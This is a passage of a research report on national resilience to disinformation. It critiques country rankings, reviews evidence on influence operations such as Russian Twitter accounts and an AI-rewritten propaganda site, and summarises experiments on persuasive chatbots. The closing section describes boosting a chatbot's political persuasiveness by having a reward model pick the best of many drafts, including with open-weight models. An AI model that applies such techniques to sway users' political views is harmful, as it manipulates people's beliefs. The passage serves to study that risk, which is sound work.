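If most people consulted the same few chatbots, their own answers could converge. Every gap described above would narrow, and the country would look healthier. Yang and colleagues argue that AI is already making ideas more alike. There is some experimental evidence of this in writing. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that people given story ideas by an LLM wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike. There is little evidence that the same is happening to political beliefs.

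The danger of everyone agreeing is that they all make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,001 people answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will almost always be right, because individual errors largely cancel out. Now suppose they all copy a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. Each person is right much more often, and no two groups disagree. But the majority is now wrong on one question in ten, and nobody has the right answer to those questions. Real people's errors are never fully independent, since friends and fellow party members share sources, so the actual loss in the majority's accuracy would be smaller.

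Coverage, one of the nine senses of polarization that Bramson and colleagues describe, can reveal convergence on policy questions. Researchers divide the scale into bands and count the empty ones. If everyone answered between 41 and 49 on a 100-point scale, the gap between camps would be close to zero, but nine of the ten 10-point bands would be empty. On factual questions, agreement on the right answer is welcome, so the mistakes are more informative. Researchers could ask questions with several wrong options and measure how often people who are wrong choose the same one. If that rate rose among heavy chatbot users but not among other people, it would suggest that the heavy users were copying their errors from a common source.

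## Country rankings of resilience to disinformation

Governments often want one number for comparing their country with its neighbours, instead of separate figures for reach, discernment, trust and polarization. Researchers and think tanks produce one by combining several indicators into a composite index. The Nordic countries usually rank near the top of these indices and south-eastern Europe near the bottom.

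### Building an index

The makers of an index choose indicators, convert them to a common scale, give each a weight and add them up. The conversion is necessary because a percentage of the population and a school test score are in different units. A common method is the z-score, which shows how far a country is from the average:

z = (country's value − average of all countries) ÷ standard deviation

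Suppose 40% of people distrust the news media in the average country, with a standard deviation of 10 points between countries. A country where 60% distrust the media gets a z-score of 2. If it also has z-scores of 1.2 on a second indicator and 0.7 on a third, and all three have equal weight, its total is 3.9.

The political scientist Julien Labarre built his epistemic vulnerability index from three indicators: how often people think they come across false information, how much they distrust the professional news media, and how far they feel unable to tell fact from falsehood, which he calls disorientation. Using survey answers from 36,775 people in 20 Western democracies, he averaged each indicator by country, then added the three together. A higher total means greater vulnerability. Countries that did badly on one indicator tended to do badly on the others, which suggested that all three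 reflect one underlying problem.

Hungary was the most vulnerable country, with a score of 3.92, followed by Greece with 3.82. The United States was fourth most vulnerable, with 2.47, and Spain and Eastern Europe also did poorly. Northern Europe did best. Denmark, the second least vulnerable country, scored −4.72.

Labarre then looked for features of politics and media that correlated with these scores. Vulnerability was higher where parties stood further apart on the left-right scale, where populists won more votes and where news outlets took sides in party politics. It was lower where more parties shared the vote. It also seemed to be lower where more people watched public television every day, though the statistical evidence for that was weaker. Affective polarization had no clear association with vulnerability. Together these features explained about 77% of the variation between countries.

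That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because with 20 countries and seven features, a model would explain about 37% of the variation on average even if none of the features mattered (7 ÷ 19). Some of the predictions are also hard to believe. In one version of the model, reducing the partisanship of the United Kingdom's newspapers to the level of Slovakia's would lower the country's score from −0.48 to −5.13, making it the second least vulnerable country.

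All three indicators depend on people's impressions of themselves and their surroundings. Confident players did no better than the rest in Truth Quest, so the disorientation indicator may measure confidence more than skill. People who recognise every false story they see will also report more exposure than people who believe them all. The American and European figures came from different surveys, so differences in the questions may explain part of the gap between the United States and Europe.

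### Structural conditions

Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020), in *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, started from the conditions that might protect a country from disinformation. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies*, which extends their work, lists seven indicators: populism, polarization, trust in the news, the strength of public broadcasting, the overlap in the news outlets people use, the size of the online media market, and the use of social media for news. Market size matters because a larger audience makes fabricated stories more profitable.

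Humprecht and her co-authors applied the framework to 18 Western democracies and used cluster analysis to sort them into one group with high resilience and two with low resilience. Balčytienė and Horowitz, in *How to assess national resilience to online disinformation*, describe the high-resilience group as the consensual, media-supportive countries of Western Europe, plus Canada. The polarized countries of Southern Europe formed one low-resilience group. The United States, with low trust and a fragmented, politicized media, formed the other on its own.

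According to Balčytienė and Horowitz, the framework defines a resilient country as one whose structure keeps disinformation from reaching many citizens. This definition leaves out what happens to the people a false story does reach and how quickly they recover. Later survey research in the United States, Canada, Britain and France cast doubt on part of the framework, because public broadcasters seemed to contribute less to resilience than the framework implied.

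*Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* tests the framework on Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, where elected leaders have weakened democratic institutions to varying degrees. Poland had the highest trust in the media of the four, which the original framework counts as a strength. But the Law and Justice party, which governed until December 2023, had turned the state broadcaster into what many on the left considered a propaganda channel, and trust in that broadcaster would have made people easier to mislead.

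The researchers therefore added an indicator of media capture (control of the media by political elites), based on experts' ratings of censorship, self-censorship and bias, and another for the strength of civil society. They also let the effect of media trust depend on media capture. With these changes, Hungary fell to the bottom of the ranking. Poland and Hungary formed their own group, while Czechia and Slovakia joined Italy, Spain and Greece.

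The paper concludes that high trust combined with captured media goes with more exposure to disinformation. Its published coefficients point the other way. A higher score on the capture indicator means freer media, and the estimated effect of trust on exposure is:

effect of trust = −0.302 + 0.365 × media freedom

If the variables are in standard deviations, as in the paper's charts, the effect of trust on exposure is about −0.67 in a country one standard deviation less free than average and close to zero in a country one standard deviation freer than average. More trust would then go with less exposure where media are captured. A likely reason is that exposure is measured by what people report in surveys, and viewers who trust a captured broadcaster won't recognise its falsehoods or report them. The model also estimates ten effects from only 20 countries, so each coefficient is uncertain.

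### Press freedom and schools

*The Media Literacy Index 2026* (2026), from Open Society Institute – Sofia, covers more European countries than any other ranking in this section. The Bulgarian think tank has published the index since 2017, and it now covers 41 societies. The institute combines eight indicators that it regards as predictors of resilience, converting each to a scale from 0 to 100, but does not test anyone's media literacy. The table shows the indicators' weights and the scores of two countries.

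| Indicator | Weight | Turkey | Greece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press freedom (Freedom House) | 20% | 0 | 33 |
| Press freedom (Reporters Without Borders) | 20% | 0 | 25 |
| Reading at age 15 | 30% | 49 | 41 |
| Mathematics at age 15 | 5% | 46 | 34 |
| Science at age 15 | 5% | 53 | 37 |
| University enrolment | 5% | 93 | 100 |
| Trust in other people | 10% | 31 | 25 |
| Online political participation | 5% | 61 | 35 |
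| **Total with published weights** | | **30** | **37** |
| **Total with equal weights** | | **42** | **41** |

With the published weights, Greece is 30th and Turkey 36th. With equal weights, Turkey would move slightly ahead of Greece, to about 29th, because its good results in education would make up for having the least free press in the index. That outcome is hard to defend, but both sets of weights rest on judgement. EU DisinfoLab (2025), a research organisation that scores the likely impact of individual hoaxes, gives its eight indicators the same maximum so that it can compare them "without imposing weights". In practice, this treats all eight as equally important.

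Changing the weights makes little difference at the top, where Finland and Denmark score highly on nearly everything. In the 2026 edition, Denmark, Finland, Ireland and the Netherlands all have 71 points, and Kosovo is last with 16. Rankings in the middle of the table are more sensitive to the weights, and governments there are the most likely to celebrate or worry about moving a few places.

Open Society Institute – Sofia singled out the Netherlands and Montenegro for gaining seven and 12 points, respectively, since 2023, but both gains appear to come almost entirely from a mistake in the data.

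The school results come from PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds. The index's data table gives the Netherlands a reading score of 501, but the Dutch score in the OECD's *PISA 2022* (2023) is 459. New Zealand, the next country alphabetically, scored 501. The table also puts the Dutch scores in Montenegro's row and Montenegro's much lower scores in Moldova's. Someone seems to have pasted part of the list one row out of place.

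With the correct scores and the published weights, the Netherlands would have about 65 points instead of 71 and would rank eighth, as it did in 2023. Montenegro would have about 33 points instead of 44, compared with 32 in 2023.

Even with correct data, it is unclear how well the Media Literacy Index predicts people's judgement. Switzerland ranks eighth of 41 countries in the index but was third from last of the 21 in Truth Quest. Truth Quest's percentages may favour suspicious players, so the game doesn't settle which ranking is better. The index gives education 45% of its weight, partly because research links education to lower belief in conspiracy theories. But Sultan and colleagues found no clear relation between formal education and discernment in their American data, although reading skill might help even if years of schooling do not.

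### Profiles instead of a ranking

The Council of Europe's *Strengthening societal resilience to disinformation in Europe* sets out a method that assesses education, the media, media literacy, youth participation and culture, each in three tiers, without producing a single score. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, developed the method for a project called RESIST.

The first tier describes a country's circumstances with 24 published statistics, such as school results, youth unemployment and risks to media freedom. Analysts calculate a z-score for each statistic and convert it to a score from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong). For example, a z-score between −0.5 and 0.5 becomes a 3, and a z-score of 1.5 or higher becomes a 5.

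In the second tier, national authorities answer yes-or-no questions about what they have put in place, such as whether teacher training covers deepfakes. In the third, civil society organisations answer questions about what they see in practice. The share of "yes" answers determines the score on the same five-point scale.

The most informative result is the difference between the second and third tiers. If a government's answers earn a 5 for media literacy and those from teachers and charities earn a 2, the country probably has a policy that few people encounter. Adding the tiers together would hide this difference. The Council warns against using the results to rank countries, partly because states close to a conflict may face more disinformation through no fault of their own.

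Labarre's index counts reported exposure to disinformation as vulnerability, so a country that Russia targets heavily could look weak even if its citizens rejected nearly everything they saw.

The Council's method has governments assess themselves in the second tier, and they have a reason to be generous. Its five-point scale is also coarse. A country's z-score could fall from 0.4 to −0.4 without changing its score of 3, but a further fall of 0.1 would lower the score to 2.

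### Ten indexes compared

*Resilience and vulnerability to misinformation and disinformation in political information environments* (Esser, Solis, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a review by the International Panel on the Information Environment, sorts ten published indexes from scholars, think tanks, advocacy groups and technology companies into types and compares their methods. Frank Esser, the first author, also helped create the 2020 framework.

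The review found that the indexes start from different theories, use different methods and emphasise different parts of a country's information environment. Most rely on proxies, which are indirect signs of what they are meant to measure. Structural proxies, such as press freedom scores, describe a country's institutions. Perceptual proxies, including all three of Labarre's indicators, record what people think. Behavioural proxies, such as willingness to share disinformation, record what people do or say they would do. Humprecht and her colleagues measured that willingness with surveys in six European countries.

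None of these indexes estimates how much disinformation circulates, which would require something like Science Feedback's samples of posts, weighted by views. Esser and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to compare countries' strengths and weaknesses, and using several indexes together instead of relying on one ranking.

Combining indexes helps only if they contain different information. Labarre's and Humprecht's rankings have a correlation of 0.92, but both include trust in the news, and the reported exposure in Labarre's index is much the same measure that researchers use to test Humprecht's framework. Three of Humprecht's other six indicators (populism, polarization and public broadcasting) are also among the features Labarre used to explain his scores. The correlation suggests that the two rankings measure the same thing, but not that they measure resilience.

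Some indexes are partly built from others. Balčytienė and Horowitz chose 30 indicators to compare Finland and Lithuania, including both the Reporters Without Borders ranking and the Media Literacy Index, which takes a fifth of its weight from Reporters Without Borders. This overlap did little harm because they compared the countries one indicator at a time, but adding the indicators together would count press freedom twice.

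### Following one country over time

A tracker needs a baseline, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Assessing National Information Ecosystems* (2025) proposes factors that researchers could measure for decades to provide one. Most rankings make poor baselines because their data are old or change slowly.

Press freedom scores from Freedom House make up 20% of the 2026 Media Literacy Index, but Freedom House stopped publishing separate press freedom scores after 2017. That part of the index describes conditions about a decade ago, so Ukraine's score on it predates the full-scale Russian invasion. Another 40% comes from tests that 15-year-olds took in 2022. A campaign aimed at voters in 2026 could not affect either part, even if it changed public opinion.

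Trust in other people could fall more quickly, but it makes up only 10% of the index. Judging by the published scores, a drop of 10 percentage points in the share of people who trust others would lower a country's score by about one point out of 100. Few campaigns could reduce trust that much, yet putting the Dutch test scores in the wrong row has about six times the effect on the index.

Z-scores can also hide a decline shared by every country. If trust in the news fell by 10 points everywhere, the average would also fall by 10, and every z-score would stay the same. An index that recalculates its averages for each edition would not show this decline, though it could still show one country falling behind the others. A shared decline could easily happen if the same few chatbots affected people in all of them. Keeping the average and standard deviation from the first edition would solve the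 problem.

Some indexes are better designed for studying change. *Standing Firm* (Choo and Solis, 2023) tracks the media's resilience to foreign influence in each of 17 European and Eurasian countries from 2010 to 2020. But the index measures news organisations, and a country's citizens could become easier to persuade through other channels even as its newspapers became more independent.

Nobody has shown that any of these rankings predicts how well a country withstands an actual campaign. Open Society Institute – Sofia compared its scores with two other sets of survey data and found that lower-scoring countries tended to have more people who avoid the news (63% in Bulgaria) and less concern about Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a threat to their own security. Neither is a test of resilience, since people can avoid the news because it upsets them, and Georgians, whose country scores poorly,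 are worried about Russia because it occupies part of their territory.

A better test would compare how several countries responded to the same false story. If accurate beliefs fell less or recovered faster in highly ranked countries, the ranking would have some predictive value. The invasion of Ukraine offered a partial opportunity for such a test. The 2024 edition of the *Disinformation Resilience Index*, published by the Czech foreign policy institute AMO, examined how the war had changed public opinion and disinformation narratives in each country. It relied on documents and interviews with media experts, NGO leaders and officials, which can explain why a country was vulnerable but can't measure how much accurate beliefs fell.

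### Would the rankings register AI persuasion?

The 2026 Media Literacy Index discusses generative AI as a growing threat, but none of its eight indicators measures people's contact with AI or its effect on them. The Council of Europe asks whether school curricula cover the risks of AI and whether public programmes deal with AI-generated disinformation. These questions are useful for assessing preparation, but the answers could all be "yes" in a country where chatbots were changing voters' minds.

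A country's score could rise without its resilience improving. In the 20-country version of Humprecht's framework, using social media for news had the strongest correlation with reported exposure to disinformation, at 0.84. If people switched from social media to chatbots for news, their country would score as more resilient. The higher score would reflect a real improvement if the chatbots were more reliable than the posts they replaced, but no indicator in the index measures that.

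Chatbot use could also make a country appear less vulnerable on Labarre's index, whether or not the chatbots' answers are accurate. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to a chatbot raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. If everyday use has a similar effect, people who consult chatbots about politics may feel less disoriented. They may also report encountering fewer falsehoods, because fluent answers seldom look false.

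## What past influence operations did to opinions

A past campaign is a better test of resilience than an index, but researchers have measured the effects of very few campaigns. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) describes a search by Princeton University researchers for studies comparing people who had received an operation's messages with people who hadn't. They defined influence operations broadly, including state propaganda and health misinformation, and found 82 studies from 1995 to 2020 that met basic statistical standards. Only 21 concerned social media, and only one examined a foreign government using social media to sway voters in a democracy, which is what governments have worried about most since 2016.

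Some of the strongest findings concern people exposed to newspapers, radio or television for years. Ukrainians who repeatedly watched Russian television appeared more likely to vote for pro-Russian candidates. Channels backed by China had a similar effect in Taiwan, but viewers who already disliked China moved the other way. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites a comparable case from Merseyside, England, where many people stopped buying *The Sun* after its coverage of the 1989 Hillsborough disaster. Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof found that Euroscepticism then fell there relative to the rest of the country.

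Other studies found effects from a few days of exposure on social media, but many did not measure whether those effects lasted. No study in the review covered weeks or months, the length of an election campaign.

### Russian accounts on Twitter

The one study of a foreign government swaying voters examined the Internet Research Agency (IRA), an organisation closely linked to the Russian government whose staff posed as Americans online. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that the IRA had 400 staff and produced almost 1,000 items a week at its peak during the 2016 election. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen some of this material over two years.

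*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) later gave the most detailed account of who received the posts. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in three waves, from April 2016 to just before the November election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from all the accounts these people followed, and used Twitter's list of the agency's accounts to identify the IRA's posts.

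About 63% of the users had at least one IRA post in their feeds, which implies that some 32 million Americans did. But 1% of users received 70% of the posts, and 10% received 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the median user's feed contained no IRA posts, and the average user's contained about four a day, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians. Self-described strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many IRA posts as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

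The team then compared each person's answers before and after the campaign. Respondents had rated their positions on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, from 0 to 100. They had also said where they thought Trump and Hillary Clinton stood, which showed how far apart they thought the candidates were. Changes in these answers had no meaningful relation to the number of Russian posts in respondents' feeds. The estimated effect on voting was a loss of 0.18 percentage points for Trump, too small to distinguish from zero.

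Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) had already found much the same in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, the study in the Princeton review. In October and November 2017, a year after the election, they surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. Interacting with IRA accounts had no significant effect on people's feelings about the other party, their ideology or which political accounts they followed. The people most likely to interact with IRA accounts already had one-sided Twitter networks and a strong interest in politics.

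### How much a null result rules out

A study can find no effect either because there was none or because the study was too small to detect one. The confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, helps to tell these cases apart.

Bail and colleagues' main analysis had only 44 people who first interacted with an IRA account between the two surveys, and 1,106 who had not interacted with one. A simple comparison of groups that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.43 standard deviations or more. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, that is 13 points, far more than one would expect from a month of occasional tweets. A second analysis covered two years and included 213 people who had interacted with the accounts. It also detected no effect, but it could use only one outcome, how liberal or conservative people called themselves.

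Eady and colleagues' estimate of the effect on votes is more informative. Its 90% interval runs from a loss of 1.15 points for Trump to a gain of 0.78. The estimate applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults, so the largest gain in the interval amounts to about 0.16 points across the whole electorate (0.21 × 0.78). Each voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would shift by about 0.33 points. Clinton would have won the election if she had carried Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and that shift is less than half of Trump's largest margin in those states, which was 0.77 points in Wisconsin. If Twitter users there resembled the national sample and were as likely to vote as other people, IRA posts on Twitter are unlikely to have decided the election by persuading the people who received them.

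The same interval puts a fairly tight limit on the posts' effect on the whole population, but only a loose one on how persuasive they were. If the 10% of users who received nearly all the posts had accounted for the whole 0.78-point gain, 7.8% of that group would have switched to Trump. An operation that got the same posts to undecided voters might have done better. On policy issues, the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of their 18 measures, but 0.2 standard deviations is about 6 points on the scale in the example above.

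People also did not see the posts at random, because they choose whom to follow and those choices reflect their politics. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes the influence of fixed traits, such as age, but not of changes during the campaign. For example, a growing interest in politics could lead someone both to follow more partisan accounts and to harden their views. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* raises this selection problem about Bail and colleagues' result. It also cites a working paper whose finding is likewise a correlation, between contact from IRA bots and changes in how often users tweeted and in what tone.

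The IRA had also been active since 2013, according to the US Senate Intelligence Committee, so any opinions it had changed before April 2016 were already part of Eady and colleagues' baseline. The researchers could see which posts were in a person's feed but not which ones the person read. They did not study Facebook or the hacking that exposed damaging emails during the election campaign.

### What open campaigns achieve

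Experiments on ordinary political campaigns avoid the selection problem because researchers can randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) analyses 40 existing American field experiments on letters, phone calls, doorstep conversations and advertising, and adds nine new ones run with a national canvassing organisation. The table gives the averages from the existing experiments, in percentage points of votes or support.

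| Setting | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Vote on a ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

With an effect of 0.13 points, a campaign persuades about one in every 800 voters it contacts. Kalla and Broockman's own experiments, mostly of door-to-door canvassing, also found an average effect of zero near election day. Canvassing by the opposing campaign cannot explain that result, because the other side didn't know which voters were in the control group.

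Kalla and Broockman attribute the small effect of campaign contact in general elections to party labels, which settle the choice for most voters, and to news coverage, which has already given voters the main arguments by then. Early contact can work briefly. In one experiment, television advertising raised a candidate's support by 5.4 points at first, but the gain had disappeared when the researchers measured again. The effects are clearer for ballot measures, which carry no party label. Kalla and Broockman also consider the effect in primaries clear, though its confidence interval includes zero.

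An influence operation that supports a presidential candidate therefore faces one of the hardest tasks in persuasion. Operations may change more opinions on subjects that have not yet divided people along party lines, such as a local referendum, a new vaccine or the reputation of a distant country.

The evidence for a near-zero average effect is also stronger for letters than for social media. One large mail experiment, which found an effect of 0.01 points, accounts for roughly 70% of the statistical weight in the average. The two online advertising experiments close to an election had intervals of about four and six points on either side of their estimates, so either could have missed an effect of several points.

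Much larger sets of experiments now cover online advertisements, although most measure opinion straight after viewing. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses every test that American campaigns ran on the commercial platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020, a total of 146 experiments on 617 advertisements with more than 500,000 respondents. The archive is complete, so it includes the disappointing results that are often missing from published research. Advertisements differed in persuasiveness by small but useful amounts, and common theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which would do best. A campaign therefore has to test its messages to find the good ones, and AI makes it cheaper to produce messages to test.

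Research has also started to measure persuasion over months, not just days or years. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment run during the 2024 American election campaign. Participants saw roughly 60 videos from five progressive-minded creators over five months, and their party preferences shifted more than they generally do in response to the best-studied campaign methods. By comparison, the paper cites a 2020 experiment in which about 140 Facebook and Instagram advertisements, mostly for the viewer's own party, barely changed attitudes. The difference may arise because viewers spend months with a creator they have come to like, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

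### Many views of a weak message

These experiments measure persuasion among people whom a campaign has already reached. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) combined persuasion with reach in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*. In experiments with 18,725 people in total, they measured how headlines from 130 stories about COVID-19 vaccines changed intentions to get vaccinated. They then used ratings from a crowd of volunteers and a machine-learning model to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine links that many Americans saw on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They multiplied each prediction by the link's views to get its overall impact, which amounts to the first two terms of the accounting identity.

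Falsehoods flagged by fact-checkers did more harm per view than other stories. *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre (CIDRAP), says that false claims lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 1.5 points. But flagged links drew only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links, or one view for every 27 of Facebook's 233 million American users. At 1.5 points a view, that is about 0.06 points per user, close to the published estimate of 0.05. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines lowered intentions by 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much.

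The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", which went on to say that officials were investigating why. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined.

The ratio of 46 is more trustworthy than the totals. The experiments measured people's intentions just after they read a headline in a survey, where they pay more attention than on Facebook, and the effects of repeated views may not simply add up. Correcting for these problems would shrink both totals but leave the ratio unchanged if the correction were proportionally the same for both kinds of story. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports the research team's estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans might otherwise have been vaccinated. That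 estimate depends on the totals, so it is much less reliable. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes from other experiments that misinformation has a small average effect on health intentions.

No foreign operator wrote the *Tribune* headline, though one could exploit the same arithmetic by promoting true but alarming stories from respectable newspapers instead of inventing its own. Such a story might be classed as credible in the fact-checked samples used to measure prevalence, and people would score higher on a discernment test for believing it.

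### State media and influencers

Foreign propaganda competes for attention with everything else in a feed. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a working copy of TikTok and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some participants' feeds contained videos from Chinese state media, and others contained videos by influencers who praise China but have no formal tie to its government. A control group saw only videos on other subjects. Most participants could skip videos, as on the real app.

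The influencers made people more favourable to China, by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale for each minute watched. State media made them less favourable, by about 0.05 points a minute, and angrier. The influencers' most effective videos showed modern cities and electric cars, while the state broadcasters' videos lowered opinions of China most when they criticised the United States or showed off Chinese power. Neither kind of video changed how many people were willing to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over Tiananmen. The influencers and the broadcasters made different videos, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the messenger from the effect of the message. It also did not measure whether the effects lasted beyond the session.

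Reach was modest too. The team searched TikTok for videos tagged "#China" and found only 204 pro-China influencers among some 23,000 accounts. About 10% of the influencers' videos had at least 2.5 million views, twice the share for state media, but they still appeared fairly rarely in users' feeds. An earlier experiment cited by Incerti and colleagues found that the people most persuaded by Chinese state television are the least likely to choose to watch it. A survey experiment that makes everyone watch will therefore overstate such a channel's effect. Influencers, however, may reach people who would avoid state television, because viewers don't think of their videos as propaganda.

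Incerti and colleagues studied opinions of a foreign country, a subject on which most Americans have no party label to guide them. This may help explain why four minutes of video changed opinions when eight months of IRA tweets did not, though attitudes measured seconds after a video are also much easier to change than votes.

### A propaganda site that adopted AI

Researchers had an unusual chance to see what generative AI does for a real influence operation when the Russian operators of DC Weekly began using it in September 2023. The website posed as a Washington news outlet, with invented journalists, and had until then mostly copied articles from hyperpartisan American sites and from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. From 20 September the operators used an OpenAI language model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. They carelessly published some of the model's notes,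 including a note that the text favoured Republicans and Trump "while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light".

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. After the switch, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. The researchers left out the two months just before the switch, when output had dipped, to avoid exaggerating the gain. Other things may have changed at the same time, such as the number of staff.

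They also report that the content became more varied, because its average entropy, a statistical measure of variety, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But they calculated entropy for each article before averaging, so the rise shows that a typical article mixed more topics, not that the site covered more. The wider range of sources is better evidence that the site's content became more varied.

The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site switched to AI and ten published after. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was not significant, and participants found the site equally credible either way. AI had made the articles cheaper to produce without significantly changing their persuasiveness. The result agrees with an earlier experiment by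 Josh Goldstein and colleagues, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). However, the model was GPT-3, from 2020, and professional partisan writers had written the older articles, which makes the comparison demanding.

Wack and colleagues could not measure how many people read the site, and publishing more articles doesn't necessarily bring more readers. The rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look genuine when the operators planted an invented story, such as the claim that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media accounts repeated the yacht story, as did members of the US Congress, which puts it in the fifth of the Breakout Scale's six categories. But nobody measured how many Americans came to believe it, or whether it changed anyone's view on aid to Ukraine.

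Bateman and Jackson (2024), in *Countering Disinformation Effectively*, doubted that generative AI would transform disinformation, because realistic and personalized falsehoods are not necessarily what drives people's beliefs. The DC Weekly case fits that view for articles, but it is not evidence about conversations with a chatbot.

The elections of 2025 and 2026 have so far added little evidence about the effects of influence operations. In Moldova, the pro-European governing party kept its majority in September 2025 despite a heavy Russian-backed campaign online. The campaign may have failed to change votes, or it may have reduced the party's share by several points without ending its majority. We can't tell which from the result, because nobody knows how people would have voted without the campaign. Eady and colleagues linked individual voters' exposure to their votes for 2016, but researchers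 appear not to have done this for any of the recent elections. Repeating that study would be harder now, because it relied on posts that researchers could download from Twitter and on the company's list of Russian accounts. X, as Twitter is now called, turned down Science Feedback's request for data.

### Effects that reach everyone

An operation can also do damage by being discovered. Eady and colleagues suggest that the IRA's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded. Doubts about whether Trump had won legitimately in 2016 increased mistrust of the electoral system, which may have made people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. Facebook's investigators use the term "perception hacking" for operators deliberately exaggerating their influence to make people think that manipulation is everywhere.

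Neither Twitter study could have detected such an effect. Both compared people who had received IRA posts with people who hadn't, but news about Russian interference reached both groups. If the news lowered everyone's trust in elections by five points, the difference between the groups would still be zero. The studies also didn't measure trust in elections.

In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom polls had put in single figures, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Declassified intelligence documents then described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok, and the Constitutional Court annulled the vote. Nicușor Dan, a pro-European candidate, won the rerun in May 2025. Nobody has established how many of Georgescu's votes the campaign produced. But the annulment affected every Romanian voter, including those who had never used TikTok, and it gave people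 who already distrusted the courts another reason to distrust them.

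## What experiments with persuasive chatbots have found

Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot, but they could not have randomly assigned half of Romania to see a TikTok campaign. These chatbot experiments now cover well over 100,000 people, mostly in Britain and the United States. They have consistently found that one conversation can move political opinion by several points or more, a large effect compared with those of letters and phone calls. Their findings conflict on why this happens, and few of the experiments test effects outside a survey.

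### The largest experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments that Kobi Hackenburg's team at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions ran between December 2024 and May 2025. The team recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a marketplace for paid survey participants, to talk with one of 19 LLMs. In each conversation, the model had instructions to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

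Conversations with a chatbot were more persuasive than a written message. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's ratings by about 7 points out of 100, while a conversation with the same model moved them by about 10, or 41% more. For GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive persuasion was not clearly better than a generic message. The two results may be compatible, because a smaller experiment could easily miss a 3-point difference. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, reliably detecting that difference takes about 1,600 people in each group.

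Model size mattered less than many people had feared. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness. Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text, could matter more. OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive.

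Hackenburg's team also tried to make models more persuasive, mainly with a reward model, which is a model that scores text. They trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations with known changes in opinion, so that it could predict from an unfinished conversation how far the person's opinion would move. They used its scores to select the chatbot's replies, not to train the chatbot. Each time a participant wrote something, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

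Having a reward model choose among drafts added 2.3 points on average to models whose weights anyone can download. Llama 3.1 8B, a small one, went from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People can therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading company's best model or its permission. The most advanced commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the reward model's choice to matter much.

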